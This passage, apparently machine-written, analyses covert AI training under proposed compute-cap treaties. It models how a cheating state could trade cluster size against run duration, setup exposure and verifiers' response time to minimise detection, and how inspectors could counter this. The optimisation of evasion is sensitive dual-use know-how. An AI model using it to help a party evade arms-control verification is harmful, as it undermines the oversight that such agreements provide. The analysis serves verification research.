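# Cluster size and run duration in covert AI training: how the chance of detection depends on each

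## What is hidden, and why size trades against time

Covert AI training is the training of an AI model in secret, in breach of an agreement that limits such training. No treaty of this kind is in force, but researchers have drafted several, which usually limit *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The drafters are worried about what the finished model will be able to do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, whereas people with access to the chips can count operations.

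One such draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work towards superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval. Further training of existing models would have a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP, because the weights of many large models are already public and nobody can recall them.

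The same draft would also require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip rated at 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly anyone would exceed the threshold by accident.

Other drafts set higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give a number for the compute cap: 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's, 10^25 in Al Ramiah and colleagues', and 10^27 in both Miotti and colleagues' and Aguirre's. Miotti and Aguirre also cap the speed of computing, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second, which is about the rated speed of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A party that obeyed the speed cap would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP under Miotti's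 proposal and about four months under Aguirre's. MIRI's limit of 16 chips has the same purpose, to make an illegal run on unmonitored hardware too slow to be practical. All three proposals therefore already rely on the trade between size and time that a cheater has to work with.

### What the cheater has to hide

A party could break a cap by misusing chips that inspectors already watch, or by training on chips that it never declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat these as separate tasks for the verifier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogues 28 ways to check compliance, also puts covert projects in their own group. Undeclared chips look like the harder problem, because inspectors in a declared data centre know where to look and can have the power cut as a last resort. Inspectors searching for hidden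 chips have no such fallback, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of a verification regime to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks.

A hidden cluster does leave outward traces, or *signatures*. Four of them matter most:

- **Power.** A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, and that electricity has to come from a grid or from generators that others can monitor.
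- **Heat.** Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the site needs cooling equipment, some of which has to stand outdoors where a satellite can photograph it.
- **Procurement.** Only a few firms make advanced AI chips and their key components, so a large purchase leaves sales records, shipping papers or a gap in somebody's accounts.
- **Personnel.** The people who build and run the cluster may talk, to a whistleblower programme, to a foreign intelligence service or by accident, and Baker and colleagues note that a whistleblower programme's success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay.

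*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, sorts these methods by whose cooperation they need. A foreign government can use some without the suspected state's consent, while others depend on that state or on the chip makers joining the agreement. A cheating state therefore cannot refuse satellite surveillance, though it can refuse an inspection if it accepts some added suspicion.

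### How long a run takes

The run duration follows from simple arithmetic. If one chip performs *r* useful operations per second, then *N* chips perform *N × r* per second, and in *T* seconds they perform *N × r × T*. Setting that equal to the training compute *F* and solving for the time gives

T = F / (N × r)

The term *r* is hard to estimate because chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, from memory or from one another, and so never reach their rated speed. The figures below assume r = 4×10^14 FLOP per second, which is an H100 at about 40% utilisation. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public database of AI training runs, had utilisation estimates for only 22 models when it analysed the growth of training compute, and left utilisation out of its main results.

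With that value, 10,000 chips perform 4×10^18 operations per second and take 2.5×10^7 seconds, or 289 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. The same calculation gives the other entries.

| Training compute | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (MIRI's cap on further training) | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's main cap) | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
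| 10^26 FLOP | 79 years | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 396 years | 40 years | 4.0 years | 145 days |

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, is at the top of the published range. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question that opened in September 2025, cited it as the largest model to date by Epoch AI's estimate. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Larger runs have probably taken place without a public estimate, because developers often keep the figure secret and training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would occupy 100,000 chips for about two years.

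The relevant row depends on the cheater's goal. Crossing 10^24 FLOP is easy but would gain the cheater little, since Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above that line in mid-2025. (They set the cap low as a buffer against better algorithms.) A state that risks its standing in a treaty presumably wants a model better than those everyone already has. That points to the lower rows, where 1,000 chips are close to useless and the choice is between tens of thousands and hundreds of thousands. The exception is further training of an existing open model, where 100 chips can breach the 10^23 cap in a month.

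The table's entries are rough estimates. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit operations and 50% utilisation, which puts *r* near 10^15. At that speed, 16 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, rather than the five years given by the slower value used here, and every entry in the table would shrink by the same factor of 2.5. The entries in hours and minutes are unrealistically short, because a job split across that many chips for so little time would lose much of its speed to communication between them.

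The formula also covers only a single successful run, but real projects do a great deal of computing before that. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the large AI companies run compute-heavy experiments to find out which training methods work before they commit to a long run. A covert project that could not get its methods from elsewhere would have to do the same on its hidden chips, which would be at risk of detection the whole time.

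*F* also changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 289 days to train on 10,000 chips this year would take about 96 days on the same chips next year, or 289 days on about 3,300 chips. This is a large part of why their draft restricts research as well as training.

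Epoch AI estimates that for openly run projects, training for more than about nine months is not worthwhile (its median is 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2). Hardware and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer does better to start later with better tools than to keep training with old ones. This reasoning is much weaker under an agreement that restricts research and tracks new chips, because a developer loses less by continuing a slow run if little is improving elsewhere. The nine-month figure is therefore a weak guide to how long a cheater would be willing to train, and a covert run of two or three years can't be ruled out.

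### Detection as a rate

Time matters to the cheater mainly because each day of operation gives somebody another chance to notice. The *hazard rate* is the chance of detection per unit of time, given that detection has not yet happened. Similarly, a driver without insurance runs a small risk of a police check every week on the road, and a week without a check doesn't lower the risk in the next.

Adding up the hazard rate over the whole exposed period gives the *cumulative hazard*, *H*. Take an invented figure of 2% a month. Over twelve months the cumulative hazard is 0.24. To turn that into a probability, imagine cutting the year into a great many short intervals. The project has to get through every one of them, so its chance of surviving the year is the product of all the small survival chances, and as the intervals shrink that product approaches exp(−H). The chance of detection is whatever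 remains:

P = 1 − exp(−H)

For H = 0.24 this comes to about 21%. A second year at the same rate raises H to 0.48 and the chance of detection to 38%, which is a little less than double because only projects that went undetected in the first year can be caught in the second. When H is small, the chance of detection nearly equals H, so a cheater who halves H roughly halves the chance of detection.

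### The covert adversary

None of this would matter to a party that did not mind being discovered. The largest known AI data centre holds 1.5 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, and on paper it could pass 10^24 FLOP in under half an hour. A state willing to break the agreement openly could use its declared chips and hope to finish before anyone stopped it, which arms-control writers call breakout.

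The hidden cluster belongs to a different kind of opponent, the *covert adversary*, who cheats only if it expects to stay unnoticed. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced the term in cryptography for participants who will break a protocol's rules but do not want to be caught. Scher and colleagues apply it to capable states that may attack the safeguards on AI chips but would face major consequences if discovered. Such a state can accept some risk, but as a first approximation, it holds back when the chance of detection times the loss from discovery exceeds what it hopes to gain. If that loss would be four times the value of the model, the state holds back once the chance of detection passes 25%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.29.

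At the invented detection rate of 2% a month, that state could train for a little over fourteen months before exceeding the risk it accepts. In that time it could train a 10^26 FLOP model on 10,000 chips but not on 1,000. If the rate were the same for clusters of every size, the state's best plan would be to gather as many chips as possible and finish quickly.

The rate will not be the same, of course. Ten times as many chips draw about ten times the power and give off ten times the heat, and a site that blends in among ordinary buildings below roughly 10 megawatts may stand out above it. A disloyal engineer on the core staff, on the other hand, is about as dangerous to a small project as to a large one. Writing *h(N)* for the hazard rate of a cluster of *N* chips, and leaving aside the time it takes to build, the cumulative hazard of the run is

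H = h(N) × F / (N × r)

and *N* now appears twice, once in the rate and once in the duration. For 10^26 FLOP the cheater might choose between 10,000 chips for 289 days and 100,000 chips for 29. The larger cluster is the safer choice if it is less than ten times as noticeable on any given day, and the smaller one is safer if the difference is more than tenfold. Which cluster size gives the lowest total chance of detection therefore depends on how fast the hazard rate grows with size.

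## Theory: when a larger cluster is safer for the cheater and when a smaller one is

A hazard rate that captures this trade needs one part that stays the same at every size and another that grows with the number of chips. The simplest version is

h(N) = h0 + a × N^β

The *size-independent hazard*, h0, covers risks such as the disloyal engineer. The second term covers risks that grow with the cluster, such as those from power draw and heat. The *size exponent*, β, determines how fast this term grows. Using ten times as many chips multiplies this daily risk by ten if β is 1, by a hundred if β is 2, and by about three if β is 0.5. The constant a sets the scale of the second term.

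With this hazard rate, the cumulative hazard of the run becomes

H = (F/r) × (h0/N + a × N^(β−1))

The cheater wants whichever N makes H smallest.

With h0 = 0, the chance of detection depends on cluster size only through N^(β−1). If β is below 1, a larger cluster is safer, because adding chips shortens the run by a larger factor than it raises the detection rate. If β is above 1, a smaller cluster is safer, and a cheater with unlimited patience would use as few chips as possible. If β equals 1, the two effects cancel and size makes no difference.

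A positive h0 gives the cheater a reason to hurry, since a quick run leaves the disloyal engineer less time to talk. This breaks the tie at β = 1 in favour of the larger cluster, and for any smaller β it strengthens a preference that was already there. Only when β is above 1 do the two terms pull in opposite directions. H is then smallest where its derivative is zero:

−h0/N² + a × (β−1) × N^(β−2) = 0

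Solving for N gives the best size:

N\* = [h0/(a(β−1))]^(1/β)

At this size the size-dependent hazard equals h0/(β−1), which is h0 when β = 2. In that case, a smaller cluster is safer for a cheater who is more likely to be detected by neighbours than by staff, and a larger one is safer if the reverse is true.

Neither F nor r appears in the formula for N\*. F/r is the chip time the run needs, and h(N)/N is the risk per unit of chip time, so a more ambitious model needs more chip time but doesn't change which cluster size has the lowest risk per unit. The amount of training does affect whether cheating is worthwhile at all, and if the cheater has a deadline, it also sets a minimum number of chips. The result covers only the run itself, because the risk of building the site does not scale with F.

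### A worked example

Suppose a run needs 10^26 FLOP and chip speed is the same as before, so 10,000 chips take 289 days, or 0.79 years. Let h0 be 0.1 per year, and let the size-dependent hazard at 10,000 chips also be 0.1 per year. Both rates are round numbers chosen for illustration and are not based on evidence.

At 10,000 chips the total hazard rate is 0.2 a year. Over a run of 0.79 years, H is 0.158, which gives a 15% chance of detection. With β = 2, a cluster of 100,000 chips has a size-dependent hazard rate 100 times as high, at 10 a year, which brings the total rate to 10.1. Its run takes a tenth of the time, so H is 10.1 × 0.079 = 0.80 and the chance of detection is 55%. The same calculation gives the other entries.

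| Size exponent | 1,000 chips (7.9 years) | 10,000 chips (289 days) | 100,000 chips (29 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 55% | 15% | 55% |
| β = 1 | 58% | 15% | 8% |
| β = 0.5 | 65% | 15% | 3% |

The middle column is the same in every row by construction. The exponent β makes a very large difference in the right-hand column but hardly any in the left-hand column, because almost all the risk to the small cluster comes from h0. At 0.1 a year, h0 alone gives a 55% chance of exposure over eight years. If h0 were zero, the 1,000-chip run with β = 2 would have a chance of detection below 1%. The whole argument against a small, slow run therefore depends on a hazard unrelated to the chips.

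For β = 2 the best size is exactly 10,000 chips, because the two hazards are equal there. The minimum is shallow, so a cheater who used half or twice as many chips would face a risk of 18% instead of 15%. As β falls, the best size rises slowly at first and then very fast, to 16,000 chips at β = 1.5 and 81,000 at β = 1.1.

If a verifier in the same example, with β = 2, quadrupled h0 through a better whistleblower programme, the cheater would do best to double the cluster to 20,000 chips and finish sooner. The lowest achievable risk would rise from 15% to 27%. If the verifier instead quadrupled the size-dependent hazard, say with better satellites, the best size would fall to 5,000 chips and the lowest risk would rise to the same 27%. The risk rises by much less than a factor of four in both cases because the cheater adjusts the cluster size.

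For a run five times as large, about the scale of Grok 4, the safest cluster size would still be 10,000 chips, but the chance of detection would rise to 55%. On these assumptions, a state that would not accept more than a 25% chance of detection could train with at most about 1.8×10^26 FLOP.

### How the method of search sets the exponent

The exponent β depends on how inspectors search as well as on the cluster. Suppose they have a list of suspicious buildings, visit a few hundred of them at random each year, and would recognise a hidden cluster of any size once inside. Their chance of visiting the right building each year is the same whether it holds 1,000 chips or 100,000, so β is close to 0 and the search adds to h0. This favours the large, fast cluster. If the inspectors cross buildings off as they go, the hazard rises as the list gets shorter, and a slow run becomes riskier still. A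 cheater who spreads the chips over many sites loses part of this advantage, since the number of buildings where inspectors could find the project then grows with N.

Under random checks on individual chips, by contrast, the cheater gains nothing by trading cluster size against run duration. If inspectors draw s chips a year from a stock of C, and N chips in that stock took part in the illegal run, they can expect s × N/C hits a year. The run lasts F/(N × r), so the expected number of hits over the whole run is s × F/(C × r), which doesn't depend on N. This corresponds to β = 1, where only total chip time matters.

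If a sensor can't detect clusters below a certain size, the chance of detection jumps at that size. Suppose satellite analysts can't notice anything below 10,000 chips but notice larger clusters at a rate of 0.9 a year, on top of an h0 of 0.1. For the 10^26 run, a cluster just under the limit has an 8% chance of detection, and one just over it has a 55% chance. The cheater would need 100,000 chips to finish fast enough to bring the risk back down to 8%. A cheater who can't gather that many is safest just below the limit, because a smaller cluster would take longer and so add to the risk from h0.

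Real limits are less sharp than this. Koopmanschap and Barten assess detection methods for facilities of 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think that the largest would be difficult to hide, but that nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden facility even of that size. When the limit is blurred, the hazard rises steeply over a range of sizes, with an exponent well above 1, and more slowly on either side of that range.

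Verifiers would run several searches at once, and the searches' hazard rates add up. The safer direction to change the cluster size depends on the average of the searches' exponents, weighted by each search's share of the total hazard at the current size, with h0 counted as a search with exponent 0. If the average is below 1, a slightly larger cluster would be safer, and if it is above 1, a slightly smaller one would be. In the example with β = 2, the two hazards are equal at 10,000 chips, so the average there is (0 + 2)/2 = 1 and 10,000 chips is the best size. This test works because H is proportional to h(N)/N, which falls only where the hazard grows by a smaller percentage than the number of chips, and it applies even if the hazard doesn't follow a power law.

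### Random checks on known chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out in detail how chip sampling could enforce a limit on training. (Chinchilla is a 2022 DeepMind language model.) The chip's built-in software saves, at random moments, a fingerprint of the part of the neural network in its memory. Inspectors later pick chips at random from those a company or state is known to own, check each serial number, look for tampering and read the fingerprints. The owner must then produce records of a training run that would have left exactly those fingerprints, and a single incriminating chip is enough to expose a violation.

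Let the inspectors sample s chips in every monitoring period of length T_m, and let each chip save f fingerprints a day on average. In the notation used so far, the chance of catching a run is

P = 1 − [1 − (N/C) × (1 − exp(−f × T_m))]^(s × T/T_m)

The fraction N/C is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The factor after it is the chance that such a chip saved at least one fingerprint during the period. The exponent at the end is the total number of chips that inspectors examine over the run.

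Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine for a 90% chance of detecting a run, assuming one fingerprint every ten days and monitoring periods of 30 days. If the owner has 10 million H100s, inspectors would have to examine about 6,000 a year, or 0.06% of the stock, to catch a run of 1.3×10^26 FLOP. To catch a run the size of GPT-3's (3×10^23 FLOP), they would have to examine 2.4 million a year, nearly a quarter of the stock. For runs around 10^25 FLOP, on chips three times as fast, Shavit estimates that the whole world would need 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The 90% chance applies only to runs that reach at least twice the legal threshold, because a fingerprint from before a run crosses the threshold doesn't prove a violation, since the owner could have stopped in time.

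Shavit proves that a cheater can never lower the chance of detection by using more chips for less time, for a given fingerprint rate and a given number of samples taken after the run. In a shorter run, more of the chips may finish before saving a fingerprint, but the total chip time is unchanged, so the expected number of fingerprints is too. Those fingerprints are spread over more chips, which makes a random sample more likely to hit one. With a fingerprint every ten days, replacing a 30-day run with a 3-day run on ten times the chips makes each sampled chip 2.7 times as likely to be incriminating.

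The calculation concerns the opposite strategy, using fewer chips for longer. Shavit assumes that every chip in the run holds a fingerprint and that inspectors sample enough chips to catch the original run 90% of the time. Making the run up to 100 times longer then lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even if the original run used as much as a fifth of the owner's chips. Shavit reads this off a plot rather than proving it, but it can be proved with a standard limit. Suppose the original run used a share b of the chips, inspectors sample s chips over the length of that run, and the cheater makes it k times longer. The chance of escape is then (1 − b/k)^(k × s), which rises towards exp(−b × s) as k grows but never exceeds it. When b is one fifth, the chance of detection starts at 90% and can't fall below 87%, however long the run.

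The exponent β = 1 is an inference from this formula rather than a result in Shavit's paper. It holds when the cheater uses a small share of the stock and nearly every chip in the run has saved a fingerprint. It also assumes that the risk of detection ends with the run, which is not quite true here because the fingerprints stay on the chips. If inspectors keep sampling for a further period L, the expected number of hits is proportional to N × (T + L), or F/r + N × L. The second term grows with the cluster, so lasting evidence favours a smaller one. The 10^26 run uses about 7,900 chip-years. One extra year of sampling adds 10,000 chip-years of exposure for the 10,000-chip cluster and 100,000 for the 100,000-chip cluster, which leaves the larger cluster six times as exposed in total.

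None of this directly helps inspectors find a cluster they have never heard of, because Shavit's scheme samples known chips and presupposes a separate system that tracks every chip from the factory. Sampling can still expose a state that has diverted registered chips to a secret site, because the owner can't produce a missing chip when inspectors ask for it by serial number. Here too, the chance of asking for a missing chip grows in proportion to N. For chips that never entered the register, sampling adds nothing to the hazard rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* still favours tracking chips over looking for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly because a cheater may be able to join many small sites into one training run.

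### When looking again finds nothing new

The hazard model assumes that the chance of detection each month doesn't depend on whether earlier checks failed. This is reasonable for random checks on chips but doubtful for many other detection methods. For example, an analyst who has seen a warehouse in forty images of a disguised building will probably see a warehouse in the next one.

To allow for this, suppose that the site is recognisable only with probability q, and that if it is, somebody recognises it at a rate λ. Then

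P = q × (1 − exp(−λT))

However long the run, the chance of detection can't exceed q. If q = 30% and λ = 2 a year, the chance of detection is 19% after six months, 26% after a year and 30% after eight years, so the last seven years add four percentage points to the cheater's risk. Extrapolating from the initial rate of 0.6 a year, as if each look were independent, would give 45% after one year and 99% after eight. A year without detection also lowers the probability that the site is recognisable from 30% to about 5%, and so lowers the chance of detection in the following year. With a constant hazard, that chance would stay the same.

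This removes most of the penalty on slow runs. Once T is several times 1/λ, running longer barely raises the chance of detection, and the cheater should pick the size that is hardest to recognise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that q is 5% for 1,000 chips, 20% for 10,000 and 80% for 100,000, with λ = 2 throughout. For the 10^26 run, the chances of detection are then 5%, 16% and 12%. The 1,000-chip cluster is now the safest, and the 10,000-chip cluster, which was the best choice at β = 2, is the worst because it is large enough to be recognisable and runs long enough for someone to look at it.

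The same doubt applies to h0. If everyone on a small team is loyal, an eighth year may add very little risk, and if somebody isn't, the leak may well come early. In that case the 55% for the 1,000-chip cluster is too high. But over eight years loyalties change and new staff arrive, while a roof looks much the same in each satellite image, so a constant h0 seems less wrong for people than for buildings.

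Simulations give some evidence of how strongly repeated looks at a cluster depend on one another, though only for a known cluster with a power meter on its supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether the meter's readings can be used to distinguish training from ordinary use when the operator tries to disguise it. In the hardest case simulated, the test flagged 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. If each hour had given an independent 44% chance of detection, the six-hour figure would have been 97%. Each run kept the same rhythm and background all day, so one stretch of readings looked much like the next. In 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up on average, so waiting longer would not have helped.

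The formula with q fits these results better than independence does, but not perfectly. With q set at 87.5% to match the 25 runs out of reach, and λ chosen to match the first hour, the formula gives 86% at six hours, still well above 75%. The simulated runs evidently differed by degree instead of falling into an easy group and an impossible one. The same is probably true of buildings and project teams. If so, the hazard falls gradually over a run.

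A verifier gains more from adding a different detection method than from repeating the same one. If two independent methods each have a 30% chance of being able to recognise a site, there is a 51% chance that at least one of them can. Repeating either method alone cannot raise the chance above 30%.

### When more chips stop saving time

The formula for duration, T = F/(N × r), also has a weakness, because doubling the number of chips doesn't always halve the time. A language model learns in steps. In each step the chips process a *batch* of text, work out how the model should change to predict that text better, and apply the change. Each step must finish before the next can start, so extra chips mostly help by processing a larger batch at once. A larger batch gives a more reliable correction, so the run can finish in fewer steps. Past a certain batch size, the additional text only repeats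 what the rest of the batch has already shown.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put this into a formula. Let D_min be the least text with which the model can reach a given level of performance, and S_min the smallest number of steps. The *critical batch size* is B_crit = D_min/S_min. A run with batch size B then needs

D = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit) units of text, and S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B) steps

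At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and amount of computing. Making the batch ten times larger would cut the number of steps by 45% but multiply the computing by 5.5.

Suppose each step takes a fixed time, so that the batch grows in proportion to the number of chips, and call the number that brings it to the critical size N_c. The duration becomes

T = (F/r) × (1/N + 1/N_c)

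where F is now the compute of an efficient small-batch run. However many chips the cheater adds, the run can't take less than F/(r × N_c), while the site keeps getting more conspicuous. The break-even value for the average exponent is therefore no longer 1 but 1/(1 + N/N_c). For a cluster of N_c chips it is one half, and far above N_c almost any growth in the hazard makes additional chips a mistake. So there is a largest sensible cluster even where β is below 1 and the simple model would recommend growing without limit.

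The number of chips N_c depends on B_crit, and estimates of B_crit have changed a good deal since 2018. McCandlish and colleagues proposed predicting it from how much the corrections from individual examples disagree, which takes little compute to measure. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, tested this proxy on two open language models, OLMo 1B and 7B. They restarted training from saved checkpoints with ever larger batches and looked for the batch size at which performance suffered. The proxy was too low by several orders of magnitude. The largest harmless batch was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens (word fragments). By starting with small batches and enlarging them during training, Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model to a slightly better result in 43% fewer steps.

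Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found that the formula fits language models well and that B_crit grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text, not with model size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) supports this with a different scaling law, in which the effect of batch size on the number of steps depends on the amount of text and hardly at all on model size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports almost no loss of performance with batches of up to 2 million tokens in a run of only 10 billion tokens. Merrill and colleagues also find that model size has little effect, but they are unsure whether the levelling-off they observed fits the square-root rule.

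These results give a rough value for N_c. By the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, an efficient 10^26 FLOP run trains a model of about 0.9 trillion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Bergsma and colleagues quote a fit by Zhang and colleagues for the batch size at which a run needs 20% more text, 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. For 18 trillion tokens, that batch size is about 39 million tokens, which puts B_crit near 200 million. At one step per second, the typical pace in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, 100,000 chips process about 7 million tokens per step and the run needs 4% more text. At five seconds per step, they process 37 million tokens per step and the run needs 19% more text, so it takes 34 days instead of the 29 it would take without the extra text.

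N_c is then 2.7 million chips for the faster pace and about 540,000 for the slower. With the slower pace and β = 0.5, the worked example now has a best size, roughly 670,000 chips, which it lacked before. These figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, because Zhang and colleagues made their fit on a model about 3,000 times smaller. They still suggest that the table of detection chances needs little correction up to 100,000 chips.

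Smaller runs reach this limit with fewer chips because they train on less text. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the same calculation gives a B_crit of about 66 million tokens, and the batch size for 100,000 chips at one step per second would exceed it. The run would then need more than twice the computation and take 15 hours instead of 7.

Moving data between chips sets a separate limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled how large a three-month run could get on hardware of the H100's generation. They found that chips begin to spend noticeably more of their time waiting above about 10^28 FLOP, and that the run becomes infeasible above about 10^31 FLOP. A three-month run of 10^28 FLOP would need around 3 million H100s, each performing 4×10^14 operations per second. The limit arises partly because a model's layers, like its training steps,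 have to run one after another, so adding chips cannot shorten a step below a minimum duration.

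## Theory: how setup, response time and penalties move the best size

A faster run does not reduce the risks a cheater takes before training starts. The cheater has to obtain chips, find a building with enough power and recruit staff, and any of these steps can reveal the project. Training with ten times as many chips takes a tenth of the time, but the cheater has to obtain all of those chips first.

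*Setup exposure* is the cumulative hazard of this phase. It can be modeled simply as b × N^γ, where b sets the scale and γ determines how fast exposure grows with cluster size. If every chip carries the same small risk of appearing in someone's records, γ is 1. If an order for 10,000 chips attracts hardly more attention than an order for 1,000, γ is below 1, and if large orders stand out, it is above 1. Some setup risks, such as the first approach to a supplier, are the same for a project of any size. They add to the total but don't affect which size is best, so the formula leaves them out.

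### A best size even without a growing hazard

Take a case that strongly favoured large clusters, in which the hazard rate during the run is h0 whatever the number of chips. With setup exposure added, the cumulative hazard of the whole project is

H = (F/r) × h0/N + b × N^γ

The first term falls as the cluster grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best size:

N\*^(γ+1) = (F/r) × h0/(b × γ)

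Suppose a cheater wants a 10^26 FLOP model, h0 is 0.2 a year, γ is 1, and the setup exposure is 0.05 for 10,000 chips, which equals three months at a hazard rate of 0.2 a year. These rates are again invented. The best size is then about 17,800 chips, which finish training in 162 days. Setup and the run each add 0.089 to the cumulative hazard, so the chance of detection is 16%. It would be 19% with 10,000 chips and 40% with 100,000. Without the setup exposure, the chance with 100,000 chips would be less than 2%.

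The best size is fairly sensitive to γ. If the exposure at 10,000 chips stays at 0.05, the best size is about 34,000 chips for γ = 0.5 and 12,000 for γ = 2. Adding a run hazard that grows in proportion to N doesn't change the best size, because the total hazard it adds over the run is the same for every cluster size.

With γ = 1, the best cluster size grows as the square root of F. A run with five times as much training would be best done on 39,800 chips and would take almost exactly a year, with a 33% chance of detection. Unlike in the model without setup exposure, the best size depends on the amount of training, because the cheater goes through setup only once. A longer job therefore justifies taking more risk at the start to shorten it.

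A verifier who doubled b, for example by tracking chips better, would lower the best size to 12,600 chips. Doubling h0 instead would raise it to 25,200. Either change would raise the lowest achievable chance of detection from 16% to 22%. These calculations don't apply to a state that hid its chips before the agreement began. Most of its setup exposure is already in the past, so its b is close to zero and its best plan is to use all its chips.

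### Detection that comes too late

The models so far count a project as a failure if anyone detects it before training ends. This overstates the verifier's chance of stopping a project, because after detection somebody has to confirm the suspicion, governments have to agree on what to do, and someone has to stop the machines. Mark Daley, a Canadian professor who studies AI and arms control, makes time for this response a condition for any useful agreement. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls detection "information, not a warning" if it comes only after the cheater has trained and copied the model.

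If the *response time* is L, detection in the last L of the run comes too late to stop the cheater from finishing the model, so the exposed part of the run lasts T − L, or zero if T is no longer than L. A cheater with enough chips can therefore eliminate the risk of being stopped during the run by finishing it within the response time.

At a declared site, unlike an undeclared one, a power meter can give the verifier more time to respond. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the meter caught most disguised runs within a day, which leaves nearly the whole run for a response. The disguise also slows the cheater down. In small-scale training, disguised runs needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If that held for a run that would otherwise take 29 days, it would take 56 to 106 days.

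To show how response time affects cluster size, we return to the example with β = 2, where h0 and the size-dependent hazard are both 0.1 a year at 10,000 chips. We add the same setup exposure as above, 0.05 for every 10,000 chips, and set L to three months.

A quiet run on 10,000 chips takes 289 days, and the last three months are safe. The remaining 0.54 years, at a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, contribute 0.108. Adding the setup exposure of 0.05 gives 0.158, or a 15% chance of detection in time. A fast run on about 31,700 chips takes three months, so none of its run time is exposed, however conspicuous the site is. Its setup exposure alone is 0.158, so its chance of detection in time is also 15%.

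Both sizes are local minima, since a small change to either raises the chance of detection in time. Between them the chance rises only to 16%, so the choice of size hardly matters for this run. It matters much more for a run five times as large, where the minima are at 10,000 and 158,000 chips. Each of those has a 55% chance of detection in time, compared with 87% for a cluster of 88,000 chips, which would be large enough to attract attention but too slow to finish before the response.

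The response time decides which option is safer for the cheater. The table gives the chances of detection in time for the 10^26 run.

| Response time | Quiet run on 10,000 chips | Run just fast enough to beat the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 17% | 38% (95,100 chips) |
| 2 months | 16% | 21% (47,500 chips) |
| 3 months | 15% | 15% (31,700 chips) |
| 6 months | 10% | 8% (15,800 chips) |

The quiet run is safer when the response time is two months, but not when it is six. With γ = 1, a quiet cluster and the fast one are equally safe when the response time equals the quiet cluster's setup exposure divided by its hazard rate. Here that is 0.05 divided by 0.2 per year, or three months. The amount of training doesn't affect this condition, so the tie at three months also held for the run five times as large.

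A verifier gains much more from cutting its response time from six months to three than from cutting it further to one. The first cut raises the cheater's lowest achievable risk from 8% to 15%. The second raises it only to 17%, because the cheater can still choose a quiet cluster. On these numbers, a verifier that can respond within three months should put further effort into finding quiet clusters, and one that needs six should first speed up its response.

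This analysis assumes that detection during setup always stops the project. That is true by definition if the run lasts at least L, because even on the last day of construction the verifier has the whole run left to act. If the run is shorter than L, detection late in the setup also comes too late, and the response could not stop a state that completed the entire project within L. The assumption could also fail because a half-built data centre is weak evidence of a violation, and other governments may be unwilling to act on it. In that case the true response time for early detections is longer than L, which makes the large, fast cluster safer for the state than the table suggests.

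### What the cheater stands to gain and lose

The lowest chance of detection may still be too high for the cheater to accept. Let V be the value of a finished model to the cheater and C the loss if the verifier catches it and stops the run, both measured against complying with the agreement. The expected gain from cheating is (1 − P) × V − P × C, which is positive only if

P < V/(V + C)

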